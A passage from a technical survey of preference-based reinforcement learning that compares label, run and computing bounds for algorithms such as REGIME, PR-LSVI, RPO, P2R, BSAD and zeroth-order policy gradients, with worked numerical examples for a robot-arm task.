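### Why the theorem gives 26 billion labels

The label bound for the same small task isn't a realistic budget either. Suppose a run's total reward lies between 0 and 1, so that κ is 5.1 and ε is a tenth of the largest total. The smallest permitted λ is 40, and the theorem gives

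$$\frac{\lambda\kappa^2B^2R^2H^4d^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{40\times5.1^2\times10^4\times5^2}{0.1^2}\approx2.6\times10^{10}.$$

At ten seconds per label, one person working without a break would need more than 8,000 years. The omitted logarithms would multiply this by several hundred.

An ordinary statistical estimate is about a million times smaller. The task has 50 unknown weights, 5 for each of 10 steps. In a well-balanced plan with N pairs, the largest squared norm is about 50/N, and each label gives between 1/5.1 and 1/4 as much information as a direct measurement with unit variance. To measure the least certain difference between two policies with a standard error of 0.1, people would need to give roughly 20,000 to 25,000 labels. This estimate lacks the theorem's guarantee and assumes that the features and the Bradley-Terry model are right, but it is a more sensible starting point for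 a budget.

Much of the excess comes from one line of the proof. The squared error in the weights has three parts, κ²Hd, λHB² and H³dR²B², which add up to about 6,700 in this example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhan and colleagues replace the sum with a simpler product, κ²B²R²λH³d, which is 5.2 million. Keeping the sum would lower the label bound from 26 billion to 33 million.

The product also depends on the units of the features. Dividing every feature by ten makes the weights ten times larger and leaves the task the same. But R falls to a tenth and B rises tenfold, so the theorem's label bound falls by a factor of 100. The sum doesn't change. Replacing it with the product is valid only if the quantities in the product aren't too small, so this rescaling can't save labels.

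A sharper result about the fitted weights would help when κ is large. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* includes a bound on their squared error that contains κ instead of κ². REGIME's proof could use it without changing the algorithm, since κ enters only through the weights. For the same 10-step task, the label bounds would then be:

| Calculation | κ = 5.1 | κ = 150 |
|---|---|---|
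| Theorem as published | 26 billion | 23 trillion |
| Same proof, keeping the sum | 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Keeping the sum, with κ instead of κ² | 28 million | 65 million |

The last two rows are rough calculations based on the published proofs, not theorems. Like the first row, they omit constants and logarithms. At κ = 5.1, most of what remains comes from the correction for labelling single runs instead of averages, so treating κ better makes little difference.

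Comparing single actions also lowers the bound. With the same numbers and $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=5.1$, the theorem for REGIME-action gives 26 million labels per step, or 260 million for the whole task. This is a hundredth of the bound for comparing whole runs, but it depends on stronger assumptions.

### How low the number could go

Lower bounds show which parts of the theorem no better proof or algorithm could remove. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, study a one-step problem in which people compare two responses to the same prompt. Their method chooses all the comparisons before any are labeled, and its loss after T labels is at most of order $d/\sqrt T$. They also prove a matching lower bound, up to constants and logarithms, so about d²/ε² labels are sufficient to reach a loss of ε and, in the worst case, necessary.

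One-step tasks are a special case of REGIME's setting, so the factor d²/ε² in REGIME's bound is probably unavoidable. The match is not exact, because Scheid and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt, while Zhan and colleagues average it over starting states. For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 2,500, ignoring constants, compared with the theorem's 26 billion.

This lower bound doesn't show how the number of labels must grow with κ or H. Scheid and colleagues assume that the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, so two rewards differ by at most 2 and κ can't exceed 9.5. Their problem also has only one step, so H doesn't vary.

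Other lower bounds are less restrictive or apply less directly. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a result by Zhu and co-workers to show that, when learning from a fixed dataset, the loss after n comparisons is at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case. The learner therefore needs on the order of d/ε² labels to reach a loss of ε, even if the data come from the best policy. Pacchiano and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ on regret in linear bandits, which their own upper bound nearly matches when the transition probabilities are known. But regret includes losses during learning, so a lower bound on it doesn't directly limit how soon the agent can find a good final policy.

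Chen and colleagues' online method avoids exponential growth with the range of rewards. They argue that this growth is a real weakness of the earlier online algorithms, not just a result of loose analysis. It isn't clear whether the growth for REGIME comes from the algorithm itself or from loose analysis.

Later comparisons with REGIME can also be misleading if they don't separate labels from runs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares its own bound of κd³/ε² with REGIME's $(|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ and notes that its own grows more slowly with κ. But the bound it quotes for REGIME is on the number of trajectory pairs. REGIME's bound on labels alone is κ²d²/ε², which is smaller than κd³/ε² whenever κ is less than d.

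### The benefit of asking all at once

Collecting the labels in one batch can save a lot of time even if it doesn't reduce their number. Suppose a project needs 10,000 labels and each takes a minute. Twenty people can label a finished batch in a little over eight hours. If the robot needs ten minutes to plan and record each new pair after the previous answer, a strict round-by-round method takes about 76 days. People spend the same 167 hours judging videos either way, but the round-by-round method needs someone to be available the whole time.

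Zhan and colleagues give this as a main reason for separating exploration from labelling. They mention DAgger, an older method in which an expert shows a robot during training what it should have done. Earlier work they cite found DAgger impractical for some real robots.

An online method that collected twenty batches of 500 labels would get much of the same benefit. REGIME's single batch is most useful when it is hard to bring the labellers back, for instance when they are surgeons who have set aside one day.

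A single set of recordings can also serve several tasks. In the first environment in the table above, learning ten tasks with the online algorithm would take 2 billion/ε² pairs of runs and as many labels. REGIME would explore once, record one set of pairs and have people label it once for each task, for about 200 million/ε² pairs of runs and 103,000/ε² labels. Replacing δ with δ/10 in the theorem is enough to make all ten policies ε-optimal with probability 1 − δ, and it adds only 2.3 to log(1/δ).

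This comparison is somewhat unfair to the online algorithm, which could reuse its transition model for the next task. But most of the data behind that model comes from policies that looked good for the first task. A robot arm trained to put cups on a shelf, for example, may have collected very little data on what happens when it tips one over.

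## The computing cost and how randomisation reduces it

To plan its comparisons without labels, REGIME must repeatedly find the two policies whose average features differ most in poorly covered directions. An environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has $4^{1000}$ deterministic policies, a number with 603 digits. An ordinary planner can find the best of these almost instantly because it can choose the action for one state at a time, but REGIME's search can't be split up this way.

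### Why the search can't go state by state

Ordinary planners use *dynamic programming*, the same kind of backward pass that REGIME makes when it explores linear environments. This works because the total reward is a sum over steps, so the best action in a state depends only on the reward there and the values of the states that may follow. For the environment above, the calculation takes about 400,000 multiplications.

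The norm of φ(π) − φ(π′) depends on averages over all runs and is not a sum of per-step rewards, so the best action in one state can depend on the action chosen in another, even if no run visits both. Suppose the cup slips to the left of the gripper in half of all runs and to the right in the other half, and the arm then pushes it one centimetre left or right. The only feature is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. A policy that always pushes the same way has an average feature of 1 or −1, while a policy that pushes right after one kind of slip and left after the other has an average of 0. The average is furthest from zero when the arm pushes the same way after both kinds of slip, but dynamic programming chooses the action for each state separately and can't coordinate the two choices.

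The problem becomes easy again if someone fixes the weights θ. The product ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ is the difference between two policies' values under an ordinary reward, so a planner can maximise the value to find π and minimise it to find π′. The norm is the largest such difference over all weights of limited length:

$$\lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_{\Sigma}\le 1}\langle\theta,x\rangle .$$

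The hard part is finding the right θ. There are only two directions to try when θ has one weight, but a reasonably fine grid over hundreds of weights contains an enormous number of directions.

### What is hard and what is only unsolved

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study an agent that sees only its total reward after each run. Their first algorithm picks the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is a norm of the policy's expected visits to each state and action, so it causes the same problem as REGIME's criterion. They point out that it rules out dynamic programming and makes the search a convex maximisation problem. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time unless P = NP.

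That result covers convex maximisation in general, and Efroni and colleagues cite it without showing that the hard cases can arise from a Markov decision process. An appendix to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies the same argument to the difference between two policies and calls the problem intractable even in tabular environments with known transition probabilities. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* says only that it is unclear how to implement REGIME's search.

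The distinction matters because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. A reduction from the maximum cut problem proves that this case is hard, at least if the task can have many features. Maximum cut asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups, and it is NP-hard. In the corresponding one-step task, each of the m nodes is a starting state, all equally likely, and two actions, + and −, assign the node to a group. Each link is a feature. At one end of the link, + sets the feature to 1 and − sets it to −1, and at the other end the signs are reversed. The feature is 0 in all other states. If both ends are in the same group, their contributions cancel. If they are in different groups, the contributions add up to 2/m in absolute value. The squared length of φ(π) is therefore 4/m² times the number of links between the groups.

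The two policies that differ most are the best division and the same division with its groups swapped. REGIME would have to find this pair in its first choice, when the design matrix is still λI, so the exact search is NP-hard even for one-step tasks with known transition probabilities.

An approximate search would be good enough for REGIME, though. The engineers could rescale the feature space so that all directions are equally well covered, and have a planner find the pair of policies with the highest and lowest values along each axis. With H steps and d features per step, there are Hd axes. The squared norm is a sum over these axes, so the best of these pairs has at least 1/(Hd) of the largest possible squared norm. By the argument behind REGIME's label bound, using this search raises the bound by a factor of at most Hd. For 50 steps and 10 features, choosing each pair takes 1,000 planning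 problems, which is slow but feasible.

### A random reward is still a reward

An algorithm can draw θ at random instead of searching for the best one. Efroni and colleagues' second algorithm does this with a form of *Thompson sampling*. It adds Gaussian noise to the estimated reward, with more noise in directions that earlier runs have covered poorly, and then plans as if the noisy reward were the true one. The noisy reward still assigns a number to each state and action, so dynamic programming works.

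Randomisation weakens the guarantee. With known transition probabilities, the regret bound after K runs rises from $SAH\sqrt K$ to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, the bound is 20 times as large, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes 400 times as many runs. Drawing the noise also takes on the order of (SA)³ = 64 million operations, far more than planning. Efroni and colleagues reduce this computation by updating the noise distribution only when the determinant of its matrix has grown by a fixed factor.

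### PR-LSVI

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* carries the idea over to preferences. Its main algorithm, PR-LSVI, is for linear environments and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw random weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on this fit. The distribution is wide in directions that the labelled pairs haven't covered.
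3. Work backwards from the last step, predicting the value of the next state by least squares. Add noise to this prediction too, especially where the agent has little experience.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest sum of sampled reward and noisy future value.
5. Run the resulting policy once, and run the previous round's policy once.
6. Draw many pairs of reward weights from the distribution in step 2. Ask for a label only if the two members of a pair disagree by more than a threshold η, on average, about the difference in reward between the two runs.

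The noise in step 3 can produce very high value estimates in places the agent has hardly visited. PR-LSVI replaces these estimates with the largest reward that could still be collected, shifting gradually from the noisy estimate to this maximum. Capping all values at the maximum would bias the noise and invalidate the proof.

Comparing the new policy with the previous one keeps the two runs different. If both came from the same policy, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues, they would grow more alike as the policy became more deterministic. The previous policy also doesn't depend on the current round's noise, which the proof requires.

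The average disagreement in step 6 has a simple formula. If $\sigma_r$ sets the width of the Gaussian and Σ is the design matrix of the labelled pairs, it equals

$$\frac{2\sigma_r}{\sqrt\pi}\,\big\lVert\phi(\tau^0)-\phi(\tau^1)\big\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

REGIME is designed to maximise this norm. A computer can quickly evaluate it for two existing runs, but the search over all policies is hard. PR-LSVI replaces that search with randomisation.

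The rule measures how much sampled rewards differ on the size of the gap between two runs, rather than on which run wins. Suppose one sampled reward scores the first run 5 higher than the second, and another scores it 8 higher. The two gaps differ by 3, so PR-LSVI may request a label, even though the first run would win more than 99 per cent of the time under either reward and the label would add almost no information.

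With high probability, after T rounds,

$$\text{regret}\le\tilde O\big(\eta\,T\sqrt d+d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt T+d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3\big),\qquad \text{labels}\le\tilde O\big(d^4\gamma^4/\eta^2\big),$$

where $\gamma=\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$ and B bounds the length of the weight vector. The first term in the regret bound is the loss from questions that the algorithm decided not to ask. The last term doesn't grow with T but is enormous. For 10 features and 10 steps it is at least 8 × 10¹⁴, while regret can't exceed 20 per round, so the bound says nothing until the agent has completed tens of trillions of rounds. The theorem's main contribution is to show that polynomial computing time and an average loss that shrinks towards zero are possible together. According to the paper, no earlier algorithm for preference feedback had achieved both, even in tabular environments.

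The same paper proposes PbTS for nonlinear rewards and environments. PbTS keeps one probability distribution over possible rewards and another over possible transition models, samples one of each, and computes the best policy for that combination. It uses the same opponent and labelling rule as PR-LSVI. Its guarantees are weaker because they hold on average over a prior distribution, not for every environment. PbTS can still be hard to compute, because updating a distribution over complicated models is difficult. In practice, researchers approximate these updates by training several models on resampled data.

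### How few labels a given regret allows

Setting the threshold η to $T^{-b}$, with b between 0 and 1/2, makes the trade-off in PR-LSVI's bounds easier to see. As T grows, regret is of order $T^{1-b}$ and the number of labels of order $T^{2b}$. Leaving out all constants, T = 10,000 gives:

| b | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 |

Cutting regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels, and at b = 1/2 the agent asks in every round.

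In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than constants, logarithms and factors such as d and H. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for contextual dueling bandits, where the agent sees a situation, picks two actions and can ask which is better. Any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt T$ must request on the order of T labels in some problem. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* restates the result for general b.

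This is because it takes about 1/Δ² noisy labels to find out which of two actions is better when their rewards differ by a small amount Δ. An agent with fewer labels does little better than guessing, so it loses on the order of Δ per round, or ΔT over T rounds. With $\Delta=T^{-b}$, the number of labels is $T^{2b}$ and the total loss is $T^{1-b}$. This is the 1/ε² law in another form, because the average loss per round is $\varepsilon=T^{-b}$ and the number of labels is 1/ε².

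In the bandit setting, an agent that explores first and collects all its labels in one batch can match the trade-off only up to b = 1/3. If it explores for N rounds and then sticks with the action that looks best, its regret is about $N+T/\sqrt N$, which is smallest at around $N=T^{2/3}$. For T = 10,000, this gives 464 labels and a regret of roughly 930. To get much below this, the agent has to use early answers to avoid bad actions while it is still learning. Reward-agnostic exploration therefore suits projects where only the final policy matters.

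AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, needs fewer labels on problems that are easier than the worst case. It keeps every preference function that fits the labels so far and finds the best action under each. If the best action is the same under all of them, AURORA takes it without requesting a label. When the best action always beats the others by a margin of at least Δ, the number of labels stops growing with T and levels off at about d²/Δ², where d measures how complicated the preference functions can be. With d = 5 and Δ = 0.1 this is 2,500, although the full bound also contains the cube of the number of actions.

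For longer tasks, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step. They assume the labeller judges an action by what the labeller would do afterwards, whereas REGIME-action assumes the labeller judges it by what the best possible policy would do. Their assumption is easier to believe, but their guarantee is weaker. The agent is guaranteed to do at least about as well as the labeller, and sometimes does better, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

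### RPO and labels that can wait

PR-LSVI works only in linear environments. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* removes this restriction by handing the planning to an oracle, which can be any reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for a given reward. The reward still has to be linear in known features. In each round, the basic algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization or RPO, does the following:

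1. Draw reward weights $\tilde\theta_t$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\alpha\hat\theta_t$ and covariance $\beta_t^2V_t^{-1}$. Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the current fit, $V_t$ the design matrix, $\beta_t$ a bound on the error of the fit, and α is either 1 or 0.
2. Have the oracle compute a policy for these weights.
3. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and get a label.
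4. Fit the weights again.

With α = 1, RPO samples rewards near its best estimate. The agent tries to perform well during training, and its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$. With α = 0, the sampled rewards are centred on zero and do not depend on the labels. The agent may perform very badly during training, but at the end the oracle computes a policy for the average of all T fitted rewards. That policy is within about $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$ of the best, so κd³/ε² labels are enough for an ε-optimal policy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

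The earlier example with three policies shows how random weights replace the search. Policy A has features (2, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0, 0). At the start, with λ = 1, A is best under 43 per cent of random rewards, B under 32 per cent and C under 25 per cent. After one comparison of A with B, the distribution narrows in the direction that separates them, and the shares become 36 per cent each for A and C and 28 per cent for B. C's share rises because labels on A and B give little information about how either compares with C. REGIME's exact search would pick A and C next, while RPO only makes comparisons that involve C more likely. About a third of the time, RPO draws the same policy twice in a row, and if that policy always produces the same run, the label adds no information.

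Two facts limit this loss. First, the difference between any two policies is at most the sum of their differences from the previous policy, so RPO can look for one new policy at a time instead of a pair and lose at most a factor of 2 in the norm. Second, in every round, the best policy for the sampled reward has a chance of at least $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})$, or about 8.6 per cent, of standing out from the previous policy at least as much as it would for any reward in the confidence region. So about one round in twelve explores at least as well as an exact search for a single policy would. The loss from the length of the sampled vector, however, grows with the dimension d. The vector is typically about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the confidence radius, which multiplies the label bound by d.

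With α = 0, the labels do not affect which runs the agent records, because the Gaussian depends on the features of earlier pairs and the round number, not on which run people preferred. RPO as published collects a label in every round, but engineers could run all T rounds first, have people label the whole batch, and then compute each $\hat\theta_t$ from the first t − 1 labels. The runs, labels and final policy would be distributed exactly as before, so the guarantee would still hold. The pure-exploration version of RPO is therefore reward-agnostic in the sense of Zhan and colleagues, and it avoids REGIME's intractable search.

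### Batches and the Cartpole test

A third algorithm in the same paper, LRPO-OD, combines randomised exploration with the batches and greedy choice of recorded pairs described earlier. Between batches it keeps sampling rewards around the last fit, and compares each new policy with the one that looked best at the end of the previous batch. It needs at most about 100 batches for 10,000 rounds when there are 10 features whose totals over a run form a vector of length at most 1, the starting value of λ is near 1, and a new batch begins whenever the determinant doubles. The regret bound grows only by a constant factor.

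The evidence that LRPO-OD needs fewer labels comes from an experiment on Isaac-Cartpole-v0, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The theorem doesn't guarantee a saving. By the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, any method with regret of order $\sqrt T$ needs on the order of T labels in the worst case.

In the experiment, a program rather than human labellers generated the labels from the task's built-in reward. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the oracle. PPO is a popular way to train neural network policies, but it lacks the guarantee the theorems assume. Each of the ten independent training runs had 30 rounds, and each round had 30 PPO updates and five comparisons of 150-step trajectories. RPO therefore used at most 150 labels per run.

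Its final policy performed about as well as one trained by PPO with 4.9 million observations of the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the best performance with the fewest labels, and a version that kept the batches but labelled every pair also did well. With α = 0, all three algorithms performed poorly during training, as expected, but their final policies were again competitive with PPO's. Thirty rounds took less than three minutes on one desktop computer.

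RPO needed fewer labels than the PPO baseline but much more interaction with the environment. The baseline made 50 updates, while RPO made 30 × 30 = 900. If each update used the same amount of experience, RPO needed about 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. That is 590,000 runs of 150 steps, of which only 300 were used in comparisons. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, but a real robot arm that takes a minute per run would need more than a year.

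The test also does not show how much the exploration itself contributed, because it compares the three variants only with one another and with PPO, not with REGIME or a method that labels randomly chosen runs. Balancing a pole is simple enough that a less careful choice of runs to label might also have worked.

### Comparing the costs

The table leaves out constants, logarithms, start-up terms and powers of H and B. ε is the loss of the final policy for REGIME and the pure-exploration version of RPO, and the average loss per round during learning for the others. The table also leaves out PbTS because its bounds use different measures of complexity.

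| Method | Assumptions | Labels | Pairs of runs | Computation | When people label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGIME | Linear reward, tabular environment | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $(S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | One reward-free exploration, then one NP-hard search per pair | Once, after exploration |
| RPO, α = 0 | Linear reward, reinforcement learning oracle | $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$, plus the oracle's runs | One oracle call per pair, plus one at the end | Every round, but the labels can wait |
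| RPO, α = 1 | Same | $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Same | One oracle call per pair | Every round |
| LRPO-OD | Same | At most about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Same | One oracle call per pair and one per batch | After each batch |
| PR-LSVI | Linear environment | $\kappa^2d^5/\varepsilon^2$, at most one per pair | $\kappa d^6/\varepsilon^2$ | One backward pass per round | In rounds with enough disagreement |

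RPO's label bound is smaller than REGIME's when κ is larger than d. With d = 10 and κ = 150, the bounds are 150,000/ε² for RPO and 2.25 million/ε² for REGIME. With d = 20 and κ = 5.1, they are about 41,000/ε² for RPO and 10,000/ε² for REGIME.

This comparison is too favourable to RPO, because the two papers define κ over different ranges. REGIME's κ covers differences up to the largest total reward, $r_{\max}$. RPO's κ is based only on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors, so it covers differences up to at least $2r_{\max}$, which roughly squares κ. With $r_{\max}=5$, κ is 150 for REGIME but at least 22,000 for RPO. In terms of REGIME's κ, RPO's bound is at least κ²d³/ε², which is larger than REGIME's by a factor of d. RPO could probably avoid this extra factor by restricting its fit to rewards in the allowed range, as REGIME does.

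RPO's better dependence on κ comes from the sharper error bound described earlier, not from randomisation. With the same κ and the same error bound, REGIME would need about κd²/ε² labels and RPO κd³/ε². Sampling rewards instead of searching for the best pair therefore raises the label bound by a factor of d, at least with current proofs. The two bounds also define d differently. In the earlier task with 10 separate weights for each of 50 steps, d is 500 for RPO but 10 for REGIME, whose full bound accounts for the steps through powers of H.

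The largest omission is in the column for runs. RPO's bound counts only the two runs that labellers compare in each round, not the runs the oracle uses to find a new policy each round. In a tabular environment with S states, exploring once for all rewards takes about S times as many runs as learning a policy for one reward, but the resulting model can be reused in every round. With 100 states, a single reward-free exploration takes fewer runs once RPO makes more than about 100 oracle calls, and RPO's bound usually allows for thousands.

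A project could therefore keep REGIME's exploration and replace only its search. The arm would explore without rewards and learn a transition model. A planner would then use that model to compute one policy for each random reward, and the arm would run those policies for people to label in one batch. RPO's guarantee allows this because any procedure that returns near-optimal policies can act as the oracle. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions reward-free algorithms as an efficient choice in theory, but leaves open whether they can work in practice with neural networks. Most projects that use neural networks rely on methods like PPO that start learning again for each new reward.

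## Turning labels into a policy

Once people have labelled the recorded pairs, engineers still have to turn the labels into a policy for the robot arm. They can fit a reward to the labels and plan with it, as REGIME does. Other methods adjust the policy without fitting a separate reward, and some of these don't assume a hidden reward and instead look for a policy that people would prefer when comparing it with others. Only a few of these other methods can learn from pairs that the arm recorded in advance.

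### Planning with an uncertain reward

A planner that maximises an estimated reward tends to choose options whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the labels thoroughly cover one way of placing the cup, which has a true value of 0.8 and an estimate that is typically off by 0.05. The arm could also use any of 100 variants that labellers have hardly seen, each with a true value of 0.5 and an estimate that is typically off by 0.3. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 estimates will be around 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.25. The planner chooses that variant, and the arm gets 0.5. Searching through more variants makes the problem worse, because the largest overestimate grows.

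*Pessimistic planning* subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every estimate. With a margin of three typical errors, the familiar method scores 0.65 and the luckiest variant 0.35, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar method. Zhu and co-workers used pessimism in 2023 to make up for poor coverage in recorded preference data, according to *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024). An offline method by Zhan and colleagues follows the same principle.

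With a linear reward, the margin comes from the norm that REGIME uses to choose pairs. Labels determine only differences in reward, so the planner compares every policy with a fixed reference policy π₀, such as one that appears in many recordings. If c bounds the error in the fitted weights, measured with the design matrix Σ, the pessimistic score of a policy is

$$\langle x_\pi,\hat\theta\rangle-c\,\lVert x_\pi\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad x_\pi=\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi_0).$$

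The score never exceeds the policy's true advantage over π₀, and falls short of it by at most $2c\lVert x_\pi\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The policy with the highest score is therefore worse than the best policy π* by at most $2c\lVert\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi_0)\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, so the labels need to cover only the difference between π* and the reference. Without the margin, the bound depends on how well the labels cover the policy the planner picks, and they may cover it poorly.

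This search is also easier than REGIME's NP-hard search for pairs, because subtracting a norm gives a convex problem in tabular environments, which standard software can solve. REGIME needs no margin because its pairs cover every direction. Pessimism is more useful if the labels run out early or if the project has to use recordings someone else collected.

### Asking only when the reward is unclear

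Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, object to learning the whole reward before training a policy. Without good existing data, they argue, this requires solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Their alternative, the Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R), supplies estimated rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm while it trains:

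1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory, τ₀, for reference.
2. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, consider every reward function that still fits the labels.
3. If these functions nearly agree on the difference between τ and τ₀, return that difference without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, have people compare τ with τ₀ many times. Convert the share of wins into a reward difference, return it, and discard the reward functions that don't fit.

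P2R needs no more runs than the ordinary algorithm. It needs at most about $\kappa^2d^2/g(\varepsilon)^2$ labels, where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible rewards and $g(\varepsilon)$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. In a tabular environment where people compare state-action pairs by their immediate reward, the bound becomes $\kappa^2H^2S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$.

For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 1 and κ = 5.1, the bounds are 400,000 runs and 416 million labels. P2R uses only about 400 different questions, but the proof requires about a million labels for each because it allows for the errors in all 400 answers adding up. In a tabular environment, each reward can be estimated separately, so about 510 labels per question, or some 200,000 in total, would give a typical error of 0.1 per step. The labels for each question must be independent, so they should come from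 different people.

The objection to exploring first is strongest when there is only one task. In the same example, preparing for every reward takes about 40 million runs, as many as P2R would use for 100 separate tasks.

P2R also requires a known link function. Wang and colleagues prove that with even two candidate link functions, the labels may not identify the best policy. Suppose people prefer a fair run to a poor one 73 per cent of the time, a good run to a fair one 88 per cent, and a good run to a poor one 95 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards for poor, fair and good runs are 0, 1 and 3. Another increasing link function fits the same percentages with rewards of 0, 1.4 and 3. A policy whose runs are always fair has a value of 1 under the first link function and 1.4 under the second. A policy whose runs are good 40 per cent of the time and poor otherwise has a value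 of 1.2 under both, so more labels can't settle which policy is better. The same problem affects every method that turns win rates into rewards, including REGIME.

### Duels from the last step backwards

A method that never converts win rates into rewards can do without the link function. PEPS, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues designed for settings without a simulator, combines the invented rewards described earlier with a dueling bandit in each state, working backwards from the last step. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, it needs about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ labels, which is within a factor of H² of their lower bound. The number of environment steps is about

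$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^3}+\frac{S^4AH^3}{\varepsilon}.$$

In a second version, the duels in each state continue until the budget is used up instead of stopping at a preset accuracy. This reduces the first term to $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ but raises the number of labels to $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 states in total, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the second version needs 40 million labels instead of 4 million and saves only one per cent of the environment steps, because the other term dominates. The extra labels are worthwhile only when ε is well below 1/S.

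PEPS assumes that better policies win more often, which can fail when the labeller makes no errors. *Batched Sequential Action Dueling*, or BSAD, avoids this problem by comparing batches of runs. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe the procedure:

1. Begin with the last decision, step l = H.
2. In each run, explore without rewards until step l. Each action has a score that is high if it leads towards states with few visits at step l, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action.
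3. In the state it reaches, choose an action that could still be the best. Try it on M visits to this state, each time following the policy already found for later steps.
4. Choose the rival with the highest plausible chance of beating that action, and try it on the next M visits.
5. Show a labeller both batches, from step l onwards, and ask which has the higher average reward.
6. Once one action in every state reliably beats all others, fix those actions and move back to step l − 1.

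BSAD stores scores and win counts but no transition model. It assumes that the labeller always identifies the batch with the higher average, that one deterministic policy is best from every state, and that the agent can reach every state.

Comparing batches of runs matters when large rewards are rare. Suppose action 1 earns 10 in a tenth of its runs and 0.9 in the rest, while action 2 always earns 1. Action 1 is worth 1.81 on average but wins only 10 per cent of comparisons between single runs. In a batch of seven runs, action 1 wins if it earns at least one large reward, which happens 52 per cent of the time. With 30 runs, the chance rises to 96 per cent. In general, the batch size M has to be of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible reward of a run and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other.

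With such batches, BSAD finds the exact best policy with probability about 1 − δ, after at most about

$$\frac{SA^3H^3D^2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2p^2}$$

runs. Here p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest state to reach. Two nearly equal actions make Δ tiny and the bound enormous, although choosing either would be fine. A state that the agent can reach in at most one per cent of runs raises the bound by a factor of 10,000, whereas methods that accept an ε-optimal policy can ignore it if it is rare enough.

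Each label covers 2M runs, so the label bound is only about $SA^3H^3\log(1/\delta)/p^2$. But every run goes into a batch, so people must watch at least part of nearly everything the agent does. If D = 10 and Δ = 0.5, M is around 400, and a person must watch 800 runs to give one label. Zhang and colleagues think judging batches is no harder than judging single runs if the batches are "not unbearably large", but batches of 400 runs would be too large to meet that condition.

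Neither algorithm is reward-agnostic, but PEPS has a two-phase version that first learns policies for reaching every state, without using labels. A second task could reuse those policies, though it would need new duels.

### Following preferences uphill

Tables of states and actions are useless for an arm with a camera and a neural network. Zhang and Ying's *zeroth-order policy gradient*, ZPG, instead makes small random changes to the network and asks people whether its behaviour has improved. For a policy with parameters θ, of which there are d, each update has five steps:

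1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number.
2. Run both policies N times and pair up the trajectories.
3. Have M people label each pair. Let $p_n$ be the share who prefer the changed policy's run in pair n, kept slightly away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each share into a reward difference, and average the differences to estimate the gain in value.
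5. Move θ along v by an amount proportional to this gain, or the opposite way if the gain is negative.

The estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right)v.$$

For example, if 60 per cent of labellers prefer the new run, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of 0.41. ZPG doesn't fit a reward function, but it estimates the reward difference for every pair, so it needs to know the link function. It works in environments with random transitions and with rewards that aren't sums over steps.

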